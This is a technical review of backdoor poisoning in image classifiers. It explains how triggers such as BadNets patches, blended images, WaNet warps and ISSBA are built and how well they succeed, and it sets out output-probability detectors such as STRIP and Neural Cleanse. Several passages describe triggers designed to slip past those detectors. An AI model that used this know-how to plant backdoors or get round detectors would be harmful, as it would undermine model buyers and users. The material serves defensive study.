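# Detecting backdoor poisoning in image classifiers from their output probabilities

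## What a backdoored image classifier does and what its output probabilities show

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9, kinds of animal or types of traffic sign. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from a training set of labelled images. In backdoor poisoning, an attacker slips altered images into the training set so that the trained classifier gives the attacker's chosen answer whenever a picture contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. On all other pictures, the classifier works as its owner expects. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack.

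Researchers have looked for backdoors in training data, network weights and the activity of inner layers. Other methods use only the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its classes. This is useful because users can often see these probabilities even when the supplier keeps everything else secret.

### From an image to probabilities

The network passes the pixel values through a series of layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by learned weights and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer yields one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to zₘ for m classes. A logit may be negative or large, and the logits need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

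pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₘ)]

The exponential makes every term positive, and the division makes the terms sum to 1. For example, if four classes have logits of 1.39, 1.10, 0.69 and 0, their exponentials are about 4, 3, 2 and 1, which sum to 10, so the probabilities are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the logits are 6.90, 0, 0 and 0, the exponentials are about 997, 1, 1 and 1, and the probabilities are 0.997, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.001. The classifier predicts the first class in both cases because it has the highest probability. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to a stated class, usually the one it predicts, so its confidence in the first class is 0.4 in the first case and 0.997 in the second.

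The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to all four logits does not change the probabilities, so an observer who sees only the probabilities cannot recover the overall level of the logits. Doubling the logits in the 0.4 example raises the confidence to 0.53 without changing the answer. Confidence therefore depends on how far apart training has pushed the logits, and it need not match the chance that the answer is right.

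Confidence describes one class. Shannon entropy describes how the probability spreads over all of them:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₘ log₂ pₘ)

Entropy is measured in bits. For (0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), the four terms are about 0.53, 0.52, 0.46 and 0.33, which add up to about 1.85 bits. For (0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), the dominant class contributes about 0.004 and each of the others about 0.01, so the entropy is only about 0.03 bits. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log₂ m, when all m classes are equally likely. That maximum is 2 bits for four classes and about 5.4 bits for the 43 classes in GTSRB, a widely used dataset of German traffic signs. A value that counts as low on one dataset may therefore be unremarkable on another.

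### What the backdoor adds

Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it. Their backdoored classifier labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The note is the trigger, and the photograph is a triggered image. Speed-limit signs are the target class, which the attacker wants the classifier to assign to triggered images. Stop signs are the source class, whose images the trigger is meant to make the classifier mislabel. An attack may use one, several or all classes as sources. Gu and colleagues also built digit classifiers that labelled every triggered digit as the next one up, so the target class depended on the source class.

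The network learns this behaviour from poisoned training images, which typically carry both the trigger and the target class as their label. The poisoning rate is usually the number of poisoned images divided by the total number of training images, as in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024) divides by the number of clean images instead. If 5,000 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the rate is 10% by the usual definition and 11.1% by the other. This small difference matters when comparing poisoning rates across papers.

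The rate can be far lower than that. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, altered 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits, or 1.2%. The resulting model had an attack success rate, the share of triggered images that receive the target class, of 99.86%. An attacker wants this rate to be high, along with clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly.

The attack success rate can overstate a backdoor's effect if a researcher stamps the trigger on an entire test set, because images that already belong to the target class also count as successes. With ten equally common classes, a perfectly accurate model without a backdoor would score 10%.

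### How a backdoor reaches its user

An attacker can interfere with training in several ways. One is through the images that developers gather from the web or take from public datasets. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that even an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of such public data. This attacker can plant images but cannot control how the developer trains the network.

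Outsourced training gives the attacker many more options. Training a large network is expensive, so many users pay a cloud provider to do it. A malicious provider can poison the data, change the settings of the learning algorithm or set the weights by hand, as long as the network has the agreed architecture and is accurate enough for the customer to accept.

Users can also download ready-made models. Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 48.1% of participants used third-party weights, and they point to Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download thousands of trained models. In 2017, Gu and his co-authors examined an earlier repository, the Caffe Model Zoo, and found 22 model descriptions without a checksum, a short code that lets users verify that a file has not changed. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 24 comments beneath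 it mentioned the mismatch. Gu and his co-authors suspected a forgotten update rather than tampering, but the lack of comments suggests that few users check.

Retraining a downloaded model on new data does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues adapted their backdoored US traffic-sign network to Swedish signs, it classified 74.9% of clean Swedish signs correctly but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. For a network trained without the backdoor and adapted in the same way, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%.

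Concern about image backdoors rests largely on laboratory experiments, because none of the real poisoning cases that Vassilev and colleagues list involves an image classifier. Those cases concern a chatbot, email spam filters and a malware-classification service.

### Why ordinary testing misses it

A careful user tests a new model on images that the supplier has never seen. This test detects cruder forms of poisoning, which degrade the model on all inputs and so lower its accuracy. It misses a backdoor, which affects only images with the trigger, because the user's test set contains no such images.

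| Test images | Trigger | Clean accuracy without backdoor | Clean accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US traffic signs (Gu and colleagues) | Yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| US traffic signs (Gu and colleagues) | Picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| MNIST, handwritten digits (Gao and colleagues) | Small square | 98.62% | 98.86% | 99.86% |
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes (Gao and colleagues) | Small pattern | 88.27% | 87.23% | 100% |
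| GTSRB, German traffic signs (Gao and colleagues) | Small pattern | 96.38% | 96.22% | 100% |

On the handwritten digits, the backdoored model was slightly more accurate than the clean one. Some damage doesn't show in the averages, though. When the model was backdoored with the bomb trigger, its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs, the target class, fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. But only someone who also has a clean version of the same model can see this drop. A customer has only the delivered model and a minimum accuracy it must reach, and 87.1% may well be enough.

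The customer also cannot test every possible trigger, because the pattern may have any shape, colour, size and position. A full-colour patch of just three by three pixels can take about 10⁶⁵ forms.

The output probabilities for a triggered image reveal little on their own, because a good classifier might also report 95% confidence in a speed-limit sign when shown a real one. However, the label of a clean image depends on its content, so a strong change to the content should move the probabilities. If the trigger works on any image, the target class should keep its high probability as long as the trigger survives the change. A detector therefore has to change something and measure how the probabilities respond. STRIP, for instance, blends the incoming image with other pictures and flags the image if the entropy of the output probabilities stays low.

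A defender can also disturb the network itself, for example by switching off some of its neurons. A defender who has no suspicious image can feed the model artificial probe inputs instead. These methods all rely on the backdoor responding differently from the rest of the model. An attacker who knows which difference a detector relies on can try to train the model not to show it, which is called an adaptive attack.

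### Three questions for a detector

Model-level detection is the task of deciding whether a finished model contains a backdoor. A buyer does this before putting the model to use and can spend hours on it. The buyer usually has a small set of clean images, but has no triggered image and knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI programme, that the programme concentrated on this task because organisations often acquire models without seeing the training data. A positive result may be enough to reject the model, but it does not show which images are dangerous.

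Input-level detection checks images for a trigger one at a time while the model is in service, and each additional query to the model takes time. Unlike the buyer, the detector has access to the trigger if an attack is under way, because the trigger is in the image being checked. The defender in STRIP needs only the model's probabilities and some clean images from which to learn what normal responses look like.

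Only a defender who holds the training data can check whether a particular training image was poisoned. The data includes the attacker's images among the others, so the defender can train a model on the whole set, study its probabilities for each image, discard the suspicious ones and train again. Comparing images with their labels is not sufficient, since in clean-label attacks the poisoned images keep their correct labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, cleaning the data works better when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, which gives an advantage to attackers who need to poison only a small part.

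Surveys divide the field differently. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), a study of models that learn from pictures and captions, groups methods that examine training images and methods that examine test images under "sample detection". The same score can serve both purposes, but filtering training data can prevent the backdoor, whereas screening test images leaves the backdoor in the model.

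What a detector can do depends on its access to the model. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 defences, defines black-box access as the ability to submit inputs and observe outputs, and white-box access as full knowledge of the architecture, the weights and the training process. Anything in between is grey-box access. Black-box access is not always enough for detectors that work from probabilities, because a service may return only the winning label instead of all the class probabilities, and a detector cannot compute entropy from the label alone.

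A trusted set of clean images is a standard assumption in this literature, though a user who has downloaded both model and data from strangers may have trouble obtaining one. Abad and colleagues also found that nearly 60% of the defences act after training, and they criticise the neglect of earlier stages where a defence could be more effective. The TrojAI report's argument about missing training data is a fair reply to this criticism for buyers of finished models, but not for people who train their own.

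### Measuring a detector's errors

Most detectors produce a score, such as an entropy, and compare it with a threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of clean images that the detector flags as triggered. The false acceptance rate is the share of triggered images that it passes as clean. Papers that report true and false positives usually treat a triggered image as the positive case, so their false positive rate is the false rejection rate, and their true positive rate is 1 minus the false acceptance rate.

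A defender can set the false rejection rate in advance by scoring clean images and choosing a threshold that rejects, say, 1% of them. Measuring the false acceptance rate requires triggered images, which the defender lacks. Published false acceptance rates come from researchers who planted the backdoors themselves, and may not hold for triggers they didn't test.

Even a 1% false positive rate can make most alarms false when few images carry a trigger. If 100 of one million images carry one, a detector that catches all 100 will also flag about 10,000 clean images, so roughly 99% of its alarms are false.

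Lowering one error rate by moving the threshold tends to raise the other. Researchers can compare detectors without choosing a threshold by using the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen triggered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose a detector treats lower entropy as more suspicious, two triggered images have entropies of 0.1 and 0.3 bits, and three clean images have entropies of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 bits. The triggered image has the lower entropy in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

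A detector with a high AUROC can still be useless at a low false rejection rate. If it scores 5% of clean images as more suspicious than every triggered image and the other 95% as less suspicious, its AUROC is 0.95. But at a false rejection rate of 1%, it flags only clean images and misses every triggered one.

The same measures apply to model-level detection, with whole models in place of images. Each test case then requires a trained network, so samples are small. With 20 clean models, one false alarm raises the false rejection rate by five percentage points.

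## 2017–2021: Building triggers, from corner patches to image-specific patterns

The first triggers were very regular. Gu and colleagues put the same opaque pattern in the same place on every poisoned image, without adapting it to the image, and gave each image a wrong label. A defender can look for each of these regularities. Between 2017 and 2021, researchers designed triggers that removed them one at a time, but these attacks were usually less reliable or required the attacker to have more access.

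### The basic construction

An attacker who edits images digitally usually starts from a clean image x, a pattern t of the same size, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. The poisoned image is

x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ t

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Pixels with a mask value of 0 keep their original colour, pixels with a value of 1 take the colour of the pattern, and values in between mix the two. The attacker then changes the label of x′ to the target class.

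*SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023) writes the two earliest attacks in this form. In BadNets, the mask is 1 inside a small patch and 0 everywhere else. In the blended attack, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2017, the mask has the same low value everywhere, and the pattern is a full-size picture, such as a Hello Kitty cartoon, that shows faintly through the image.

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.30, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, and the trigger pattern is white at that point, a BadNets patch covering the pixel changes its brightness to 0 × 0.30 + 1 × 1.00 = 1.00. Pixels outside the patch keep their original values. A blended attack with a mask value of 0.1 changes the same pixel to 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.00 = 0.37. BadNets therefore changes a few pixels greatly (a three-by-three patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image), while the blended attack changes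 every pixel slightly.

The developer trains on clean and poisoned images together. Training looks for the weights θ that make the total loss as small as possible:

minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) + Σⱼ L(f(x′ⱼ; θ), yₜ)

Here f(x; θ) stands for the network's output probabilities. The first sum runs over the clean images and their labels yᵢ, and the second runs over the poisoned images, all labeled with the target class yₜ. The loss L is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives the label in the dataset. If a poisoned stop sign is labeled "speed limit" and the network gives that class a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6. At a probability of 0.95, it is 0.05.

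The training algorithm treats both sums the same way. A network that uses only the content of the picture keeps the first sum small but leaves the second large, because a poisoned stop sign still looks like a stop sign. The trigger distinguishes poisoned stop signs from clean ones, so a network that responds to it can make both sums small. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the probability of the target class approaches 1, so training increases both the number of triggered images assigned to the target class and the network's confidence in that class on those images.

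### A white square, measured in 2026

This construction does not depend on neural networks. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) applied it to three older kinds of classifier: logistic regression, a linear support vector machine (SVM) and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees. They trained each on 8,000 images from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. They stamped a three-by-three white square on the bottom-right corner of 5%, 10% or 20% of the training images and relabelled those images as class 0. They measured attack success only on triggered test images from the other nine classes.

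| Dataset and model | Clean accuracy before poisoning | Clean accuracy at 20% poisoning | Attack success at 5% | Attack success at 10% | Attack success at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.1% | 89.8% | 98.6% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| MNIST, linear SVM | 84.0% | 82.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.8% | 94.3% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 83.0% | 82.0% | 96.7% | 98.8% | 98.7% |
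| Fashion-MNIST, linear SVM | 76.7% | 73.4% | 99.3% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.6% | 84.5% | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |

Even 400 poisoned images were enough, and using 1,600 barely changed the result. The reason is easiest to see in logistic regression, where the logits are weighted sums of the pixel values. The bottom-right corner of a handwritten digit image is almost always black, so nine white pixels there add roughly the same amount to the logit for class 0 whatever the digit. If they raise that logit by 8 relative to another class's, they multiply the odds of class 0 over that class by about 3,000.

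The lowest poisoning rate in this experiment is still high. Gao and colleagues needed only 1.2% on the same digits, so these results do not show the minimum number of poisoned images the attack needs.

### True labels and real objects

The blended attack makes the trigger hard to see but leaves the wrong label in place. According to Guo and colleagues, Turner and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that an invisible pattern is of limited use if anyone who opens the file sees a stop sign labeled "speed limit". They designed the first clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so an inspector who checks the labels finds nothing wrong.

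Keeping the labels correct makes the trigger harder to learn. The network can already label a poisoned speed-limit sign from its content, so the trigger does little to reduce the loss. The poisoned images contain no examples of the trigger overriding the content, which it must do once the model is in use. The attacker can also poison only the target class, which makes up 10% of a dataset with ten equal classes. Later clean-label attacks used more powerful patterns. In 2019, Barni and colleagues added a faint sine wave across the picture. In 2020, Zhao and colleagues used a full-size perturbation, computed in advance to push images of any kind towards the target class.

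Digital patches also have the same pixel values every time, whereas the appearance of a physical trigger, such as a sticker or a pair of glasses, changes with the light, angle and distance. Guo and colleagues credit the first physical attack to Li and colleagues in 2021 and describe it as one in which the trigger's location and appearance may differ between training and use. The photograph of a Post-it note that Gu and colleagues took in 2017 also fits that description.

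Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) write in *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* that physical attacks have required attackers to choose objects by hand and photograph them in place. This takes a lot of work and yields few poisoned images with little variety, and a weaker backdoor. They propose using image-editing models to add an ordinary object where it suits the scene, such as a red flower beside a dog. The object is easy to see, but they argue that it can be as inconspicuous as an invisible trigger because it fits the scene and nobody compares a poisoned image with its original side by side. An object also survives blurring, compression and noise better than a faint perturbation, which such processing can easily destroy.

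### Warping the picture

In WaNet, which Nguyen and Tran introduced in 2021, the attacker warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern. The content stays recognisable, and the warp is hard to notice.

Warping differs from adding a pattern because the pixel changes depend on the image, even though the warp is always the same. Suppose a row of four pixels has the values 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8, and the warp shifts the row by half a pixel, so that each new value is the average of a pixel and its right-hand neighbour. The first three values become 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, so only the pixel at the edge between dark and light changes. In a row of uniform brightness, the same warp would change nothing. No fixed mask and pattern can therefore reproduce these changes. Dunnett and colleagues sort most triggers into those that replace pixels and those that add to them, and treat WaNet as an exception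 to both.

WaNet also requires more access than poisoning a dataset does. Abad and colleagues describe its training recipe in a 2023 evaluation of triggers, which is separate from the review of defences. The attacker warps 10% of the images and labels them as the target class, warps another 20% with added noise but keeps their true labels, and leaves the rest unchanged. The noisy images make the network less likely to treat every distortion as the trigger. Dunnett and colleagues class WaNet as an attack that needs control of the training process, as do Wang, Chen and colleagues. It therefore suits a dishonest cloud provider better than someone who plants images on the web.

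### A different trigger for each image

By 2020, defenders had become good at finding static triggers, patterns that are the same in every poisoned image. Dunnett and colleagues attribute attackers' move to dynamic triggers, which depend on the image, to this success.

Nguyen and Tran's input-aware attack of 2020 generates a separate trigger for each image. The triggers look much like BadNets patches, but their position and scale vary. A trigger made for one image does not work on another, so a defender cannot detect the backdoor by cutting the trigger out of one image and pasting it onto a second. Like WaNet, the attack requires the attacker to control training.

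In 2021, Yuezun Li and colleagues published ISSBA, which some papers call SSBA. It gives each image a different trigger, using a technique borrowed from steganography, the practice of hiding messages inside other data. An encoder network hides a text string chosen by the attacker in each image. Even if the string stays the same, the changes to the pixels differ from image to image, and they are too small to see. Guo and colleagues describe ISSBA as the first attack with image-specific triggers that works through poisoned data alone. It breaks the assumption behind most earlier defences that all images share one trigger, and in their tests the entropy check in STRIP detected it no better than chance.

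### Choosing the source classes

Most of these attacks redirect images of every class to a single target. Gu and colleagues' next-digit classifier was an early all-to-all attack, in which each class has its own target, so triggered images do not all move towards one class. Dunnett and colleagues note that researchers have explored such attacks but still concentrate on those with one target.

In a source-specific attack, the trigger changes the classifier's prediction only for images from certain classes. This violates STRIP's assumption that a trigger works on any image.

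In *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020) come closest to measuring how much this weakens an attack. They poisoned datasets with the same number of images, taken either from one source class or from all classes except the target. On CIFAR-10, using a single source class lowered attack success from 97% to 58% for ResNet-50, from 73% to 27% for NasNet, and from 85% to 40% for NasNet-Mobile. The drops were smaller on a dataset of flower photographs. They suggest that a network learns the trigger better when it appears across many classes with the same target.

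However, their single-source attack is not fully source-specific. Its training data includes no correctly labeled images from other classes with the trigger added, so the network has no examples from which to learn to ignore the trigger on those classes.

### How researchers compare triggers

| Trigger | Part of the image changed | Same pattern in every image | Visible | Label changed | Control of training needed |
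|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blended | Whole image | Yes | Faintly | Yes | No |
| Clean-label sine wave | Whole image | Yes | Faintly | No | No |
| Physical object | Small area | Varies with the scene | Yes | Usually | No |
| WaNet | Whole image | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes |
| Input-aware | Usually a small area | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISSBA | Whole image | No | No | Yes | No |

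Dunnett and colleagues call the property in the second column coverage, which is local or global, and the property in the third column consistency. Of the nine attacks they classify, seven are global, five are dynamic and four require control of training. Triggers also differ in size, position, transparency, source classes and poisoning rate, and an attacker can vary most of these without changing the basic design.

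Papers measure several of these properties in different ways. Abad and colleagues give the size of a square patch as a percentage of the image's width and height, so their largest trigger, at 8%, covers 0.64% of the area. Truong and colleagues use "transparency" for a number that is 1 when the trigger is fully opaque. Their mask marks the pixels that the trigger leaves unchanged, the reverse of the convention above. Their poisoning rate is a share of the target class, so a rate of 10% on their flower dataset means that between 1.7% and 2.5% of all training images carry the trigger, depending on the target.

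### What makes a trigger work

Earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and poisoning methods, so Truong and colleagues ran one of the first systematic comparisons. They took three networks already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained them further on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and the flower dataset. They tried a black square in a fixed position, the same square in random positions, a faint sine wave, and a "low-variance" pattern made from the directions in which the training images differ least. They used every class in turn as the target, for a total of 180 runs. The table gives the average attack success rates.

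| Dataset and network | Fixed square | Random square | Sine wave | Low-variance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, ResNet-50 | 75% | 64% | 24% | 26% |
| Flowers, NasNet | 65% | 58% | 18% | 6% |
| Flowers, NasNet-Mobile | 33% | 15% | 14% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 74% | 61% | 90% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet | 74% | 53% | 63% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10, NasNet-Mobile | 67% | 43% | 79% | 16% |

These rates are well below the near-perfect ones that papers introducing an attack tend to report. Moving the square around made it less effective in every case. The sine wave was the strongest trigger for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10 but did poorly on the flowers, so a trigger's success on one dataset is a poor guide to its success on another. None of the triggers had much effect on ordinary accuracy.

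The developer's training method also affected attack success. After further training on a small set of clean images, no attack in the table succeeded more than 18% of the time. In a separate test with the fixed square on the flower dataset, Truong and colleagues added a penalty that groups images of the same class in the network's last inner layer, and average attack success fell from 82% to 51%. A penalty on large logits also lowered it, but by less.

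The 2023 evaluation by Abad and colleagues was much larger, with 11,120 backdoored models by their count. They used four networks and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes) and repeated every setting five times. For BadNets they varied the size, position and colour of the square, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%. They froze most of each network's layers and retrained only the last ones, as developers often do to save money. This makes a backdoor harder to plant.

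Trigger size mattered more than the poisoning rate. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 images poisoned, enlarging a black square in the bottom-right corner from 6% to 8% of the image's width raised the attack success rate for ResNet from 40% to more than 90%. For larger triggers, poisoning more images made little difference.

No trigger position or colour worked best on every dataset. Small squares in the middle of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images mostly failed, with success rates of about 10%, no higher than for a model without a backdoor. On TinyImageNet, the middle was the only position that worked well. A black square in the corner of a handwritten digit image had little effect because the corner was already black, whereas a white one stood out.

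Abad and colleagues also tested the newer triggers on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the best attack success rate was 99% for BadNets, 90% for ISSBA and 59% for WaNet. At 0.5%, ISSBA reached at most 50% and WaNet at most 12%. Brief retraining on CIFAR-10 also sharply weakened both triggers, even before the defenders removed any neurons. Abad and colleagues conclude that such triggers may be impractical for an attacker who can alter only a little data and whose victim retrains only part of the network. These restrictions are less fair to WaNet than to ISSBA, because WaNet's designers assumed an attacker who controls training and so would not face them.

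### A statistical account

Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, asked what an effective trigger has in common with others across datasets and models. They consider a classifier with two classes and a constant trigger, which moves every poisoned input by the same amount in the same direction. For triggers that are long enough relative to the distance between the two classes, they prove that

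error on clean inputs ≤ R/(1 − ρ) + C × [h/(1 − ρ)]ᵃ

error on triggered inputs ≤ R/ρ + C × [h/ρ]ᵃ

The error is the expected gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. The poisoning rate is ρ, and C and a are constants that depend on how one measures the gap. R is the model's error on the poisoned mixture it learned from, and for many learning methods it shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. The quantity h measures how far the clean data spread in the trigger's direction. It is the share of a class's clean inputs that lie more than a quarter of the trigger's length from the class centre along that direction, taken for whichever class has the larger share.

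In the formulas, the attack's success depends on three factors, the first of which is the poisoning rate. At a rate of 1%, the bound on triggered inputs multiplies R by 100, while the bound on clean inputs multiplies it by only 1.01. Raising the rate makes the trigger more effective but reduces clean accuracy.

The trigger's length also matters, because a longer trigger moves inputs further from the clean data and makes h smaller. Length here is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, so a faint trigger can be long if it covers the whole image. In a greyscale 32-by-32 image where every pixel has a value of 0.30, a white three-by-three patch has a length of 2.1, and an all-white picture blended in at 10% has a length of 2.24.

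The third influence is the trigger's direction. Suppose the clean data follow a bell curve and the trigger has a length of 8, so h is the share of inputs more than 2 units from the centre. If the standard deviation in the trigger's direction is 1, h is about 4.6%. If it is 0.5, h is about 0.006%. The best direction is therefore the one in which clean data vary least. If the data do not vary at all in some direction, even the smallest trigger can succeed, because any movement in that direction marks the input as poisoned. The corner of a handwritten digit image comes close to this case.

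Wang, Kundu and colleagues confirmed the effect of length by changing the brightness of a BadNets square. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 87% with a pixel value of 15 out of 255 and 99% with a value of 30. On MNIST, where the corners of the images are empty, a value of 3 gave 91%. A brighter trigger also improved clean accuracy, from 89% at a value of 3 to 99% at 30 on MNIST, because the network confused clean and poisoned images less often.

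The advice about direction fits the other evidence less well. Truong and colleagues' low-variance pattern is built in almost the same way, and it was the weakest of their four triggers in five of the six combinations of network and dataset. One likely reason is that the theory assumes a learner flexible enough to use any direction, while image networks learn some patterns far more readily than others. Wang, Kundu and colleagues cite as support their finding that WaNet makes larger changes than BadNets in the low-variance dimensions. But WaNet was much less successful than BadNets in Abad and colleagues' tests. WaNet and ISSBA also change each image differently, so neither attack meets the theory's assumption of a constant trigger.

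### Traces that people cannot see

A computer may easily detect a trigger that people cannot see. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) looked for traces of triggers with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves represent gradual changes in brightness, and fast waves represent sharp edges and fine detail. Natural photographs consist mostly of slow waves, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike.

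All eight triggers they examined, including BadNets, the blended attack and two earlier triggers designed to be inconspicuous, added an unusual amount of high-frequency content to the image. A patch adds it through its sharp borders. Blending two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either picture alone. Triggers made by image generators carry traces of how those generators enlarge small images.

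Zeng and colleagues trained a detector on clean images and on copies altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, without showing it any of the eight triggers. The detector caught 98.5% of triggered images on average, without access to the classifier under attack. On CIFAR-10, it caught 90.5% of BadNets images, while a version that worked from ordinary pixels caught 1.4%. Half of the test images were clean, so the published accuracies imply that the detector wrongly rejected about 2% of clean images on CIFAR-10 and 12% on the German traffic signs. The 12% rate would be too high for a user who screens every road sign. When Zeng and colleagues applied the CIFAR-10 version to the traffic signs without adjustment, it flagged more than 60% of the clean ones.

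The 98.5% figure applies only to the triggers Zeng and colleagues tested, which did not include WaNet, the input-aware attack or ISSBA. They then designed a smooth trigger without the excess of fast waves. With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, it had an attack success rate of 97.25% and reduced clean accuracy only from 85.5% to 84.5%. An existing model-level detector had an AUROC of 0.08 against this trigger, so it nearly always rated clean models as more suspicious than backdoored ones. Including smooth triggers in that detector's training raised its AUROC to 0.69. Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector also needed examples of the smooth trigger, after which it classified 82% of clean and triggered images correctly.

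## 2018–2019: Low output entropy as a sign of a triggered image

When Gao and colleagues published STRIP in 2019, defenders already had several detectors for simple triggers, but these needed the training set, access to the network's inner layers or a separate search for every class. STRIP needed only some clean images and the model's output probabilities.

### What earlier detectors needed

A backdoored model may put a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker in the same class, but it reaches that answer in different ways. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) looks for this difference in the last hidden layer, just before the logits. The defender trains a network on the suspect data, records the layer's values for every training image and splits each class into two groups of similar images. If the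 class contains poisoned images, nearly all of them end up in one group. The defender then trains a second network without that group and checks whether it gives those images their own label or that of another class. On MNIST with 10% of the data poisoned, the grouping was correct for 99.97% of images, compared with 58.6% for a grouping based on raw pixels. The method requires the whole training set but no trusted images.

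Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, also use inner-layer values but give each image its own score. For each class, they find the direction in which these values vary most. A small group of poisoned images far from the rest shifts this direction towards itself, so they score each image by its squared distance from the class average along that direction. The defender removes the highest-scoring images and trains again. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet, they added 500 poisoned images to a class of 5,000, and at most seven remained after the removal. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of that for a network trained on clean data. The defender must guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and the algorithm removes 1.5 times that number from every class. With a limit of 500 and ten classes, it discards 7,500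 images, most of them clean.

A buyer without the training data can use neither method. In *Neural Cleanse* (2019), Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed searching the finished model for a trigger. For each class, the search looks for the smallest mask and pattern that make the model assign almost all clean images to that class. It minimises the cross-entropy for the class plus a penalty on the sum of the mask values. A trigger is a shortcut to the target class, so that class should need a much smaller pattern than the others. The method measures how far each size lies from the median size and divides by 1.48 times the median of these distances. It flags a class if the result exceeds 2 and the pattern is smaller than the median. For example, if five classes need patterns of size 12, 80, 90, 100 and 110, the class with size 12 scores 5.3. The method separated all six backdoored models in the study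 from their clean counterparts, though it also flagged 23 classes that were not backdoor targets in a face-recognition model with 1,283 classes. The search uses gradients, which normally requires access to the weights, although Gao and colleagues call it a black-box method. The TrojAI programme later tested this approach, called trigger inversion, on its own models.

### From blended images to an entropy score

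Gao and colleagues designed STRIP for a customer who receives a trained model without the poisoned training images. STRIP relies on the trigger overriding whatever else is in the picture.

STRIP, short for "strong intentional perturbation", checks an incoming image in five steps:

1. Draw N clean images at random from a set that the defender has kept aside.
2. Blend each of them with a copy of the incoming image.
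3. Run the model on the N blended images and compute the Shannon entropy of each set of output probabilities, H₁ to H_N.
4. Take the average, H = (H₁ + H₂ + … + H_N) / N.
5. Flag the incoming image as triggered if H is at or below a threshold.

The defender does not need to know the correct label of any image involved.

In the MNIST example, the target class is the digit 7 and the trigger is a nine-pixel square in the bottom-right corner. Gao and colleagues blended an image of an 8 separately with a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7. The predicted digits varied without the trigger, but the model predicted 7 all four times with it. They then blended each of three clean images, a 7, a 0 and a 3, with 1,000 random digits, and the predictions varied for all three. When they added the trigger to these images, the model predicted 7 for every blend. Blending therefore distinguished the clean 7 from the triggered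 7, although the model gives both the same label before blending.

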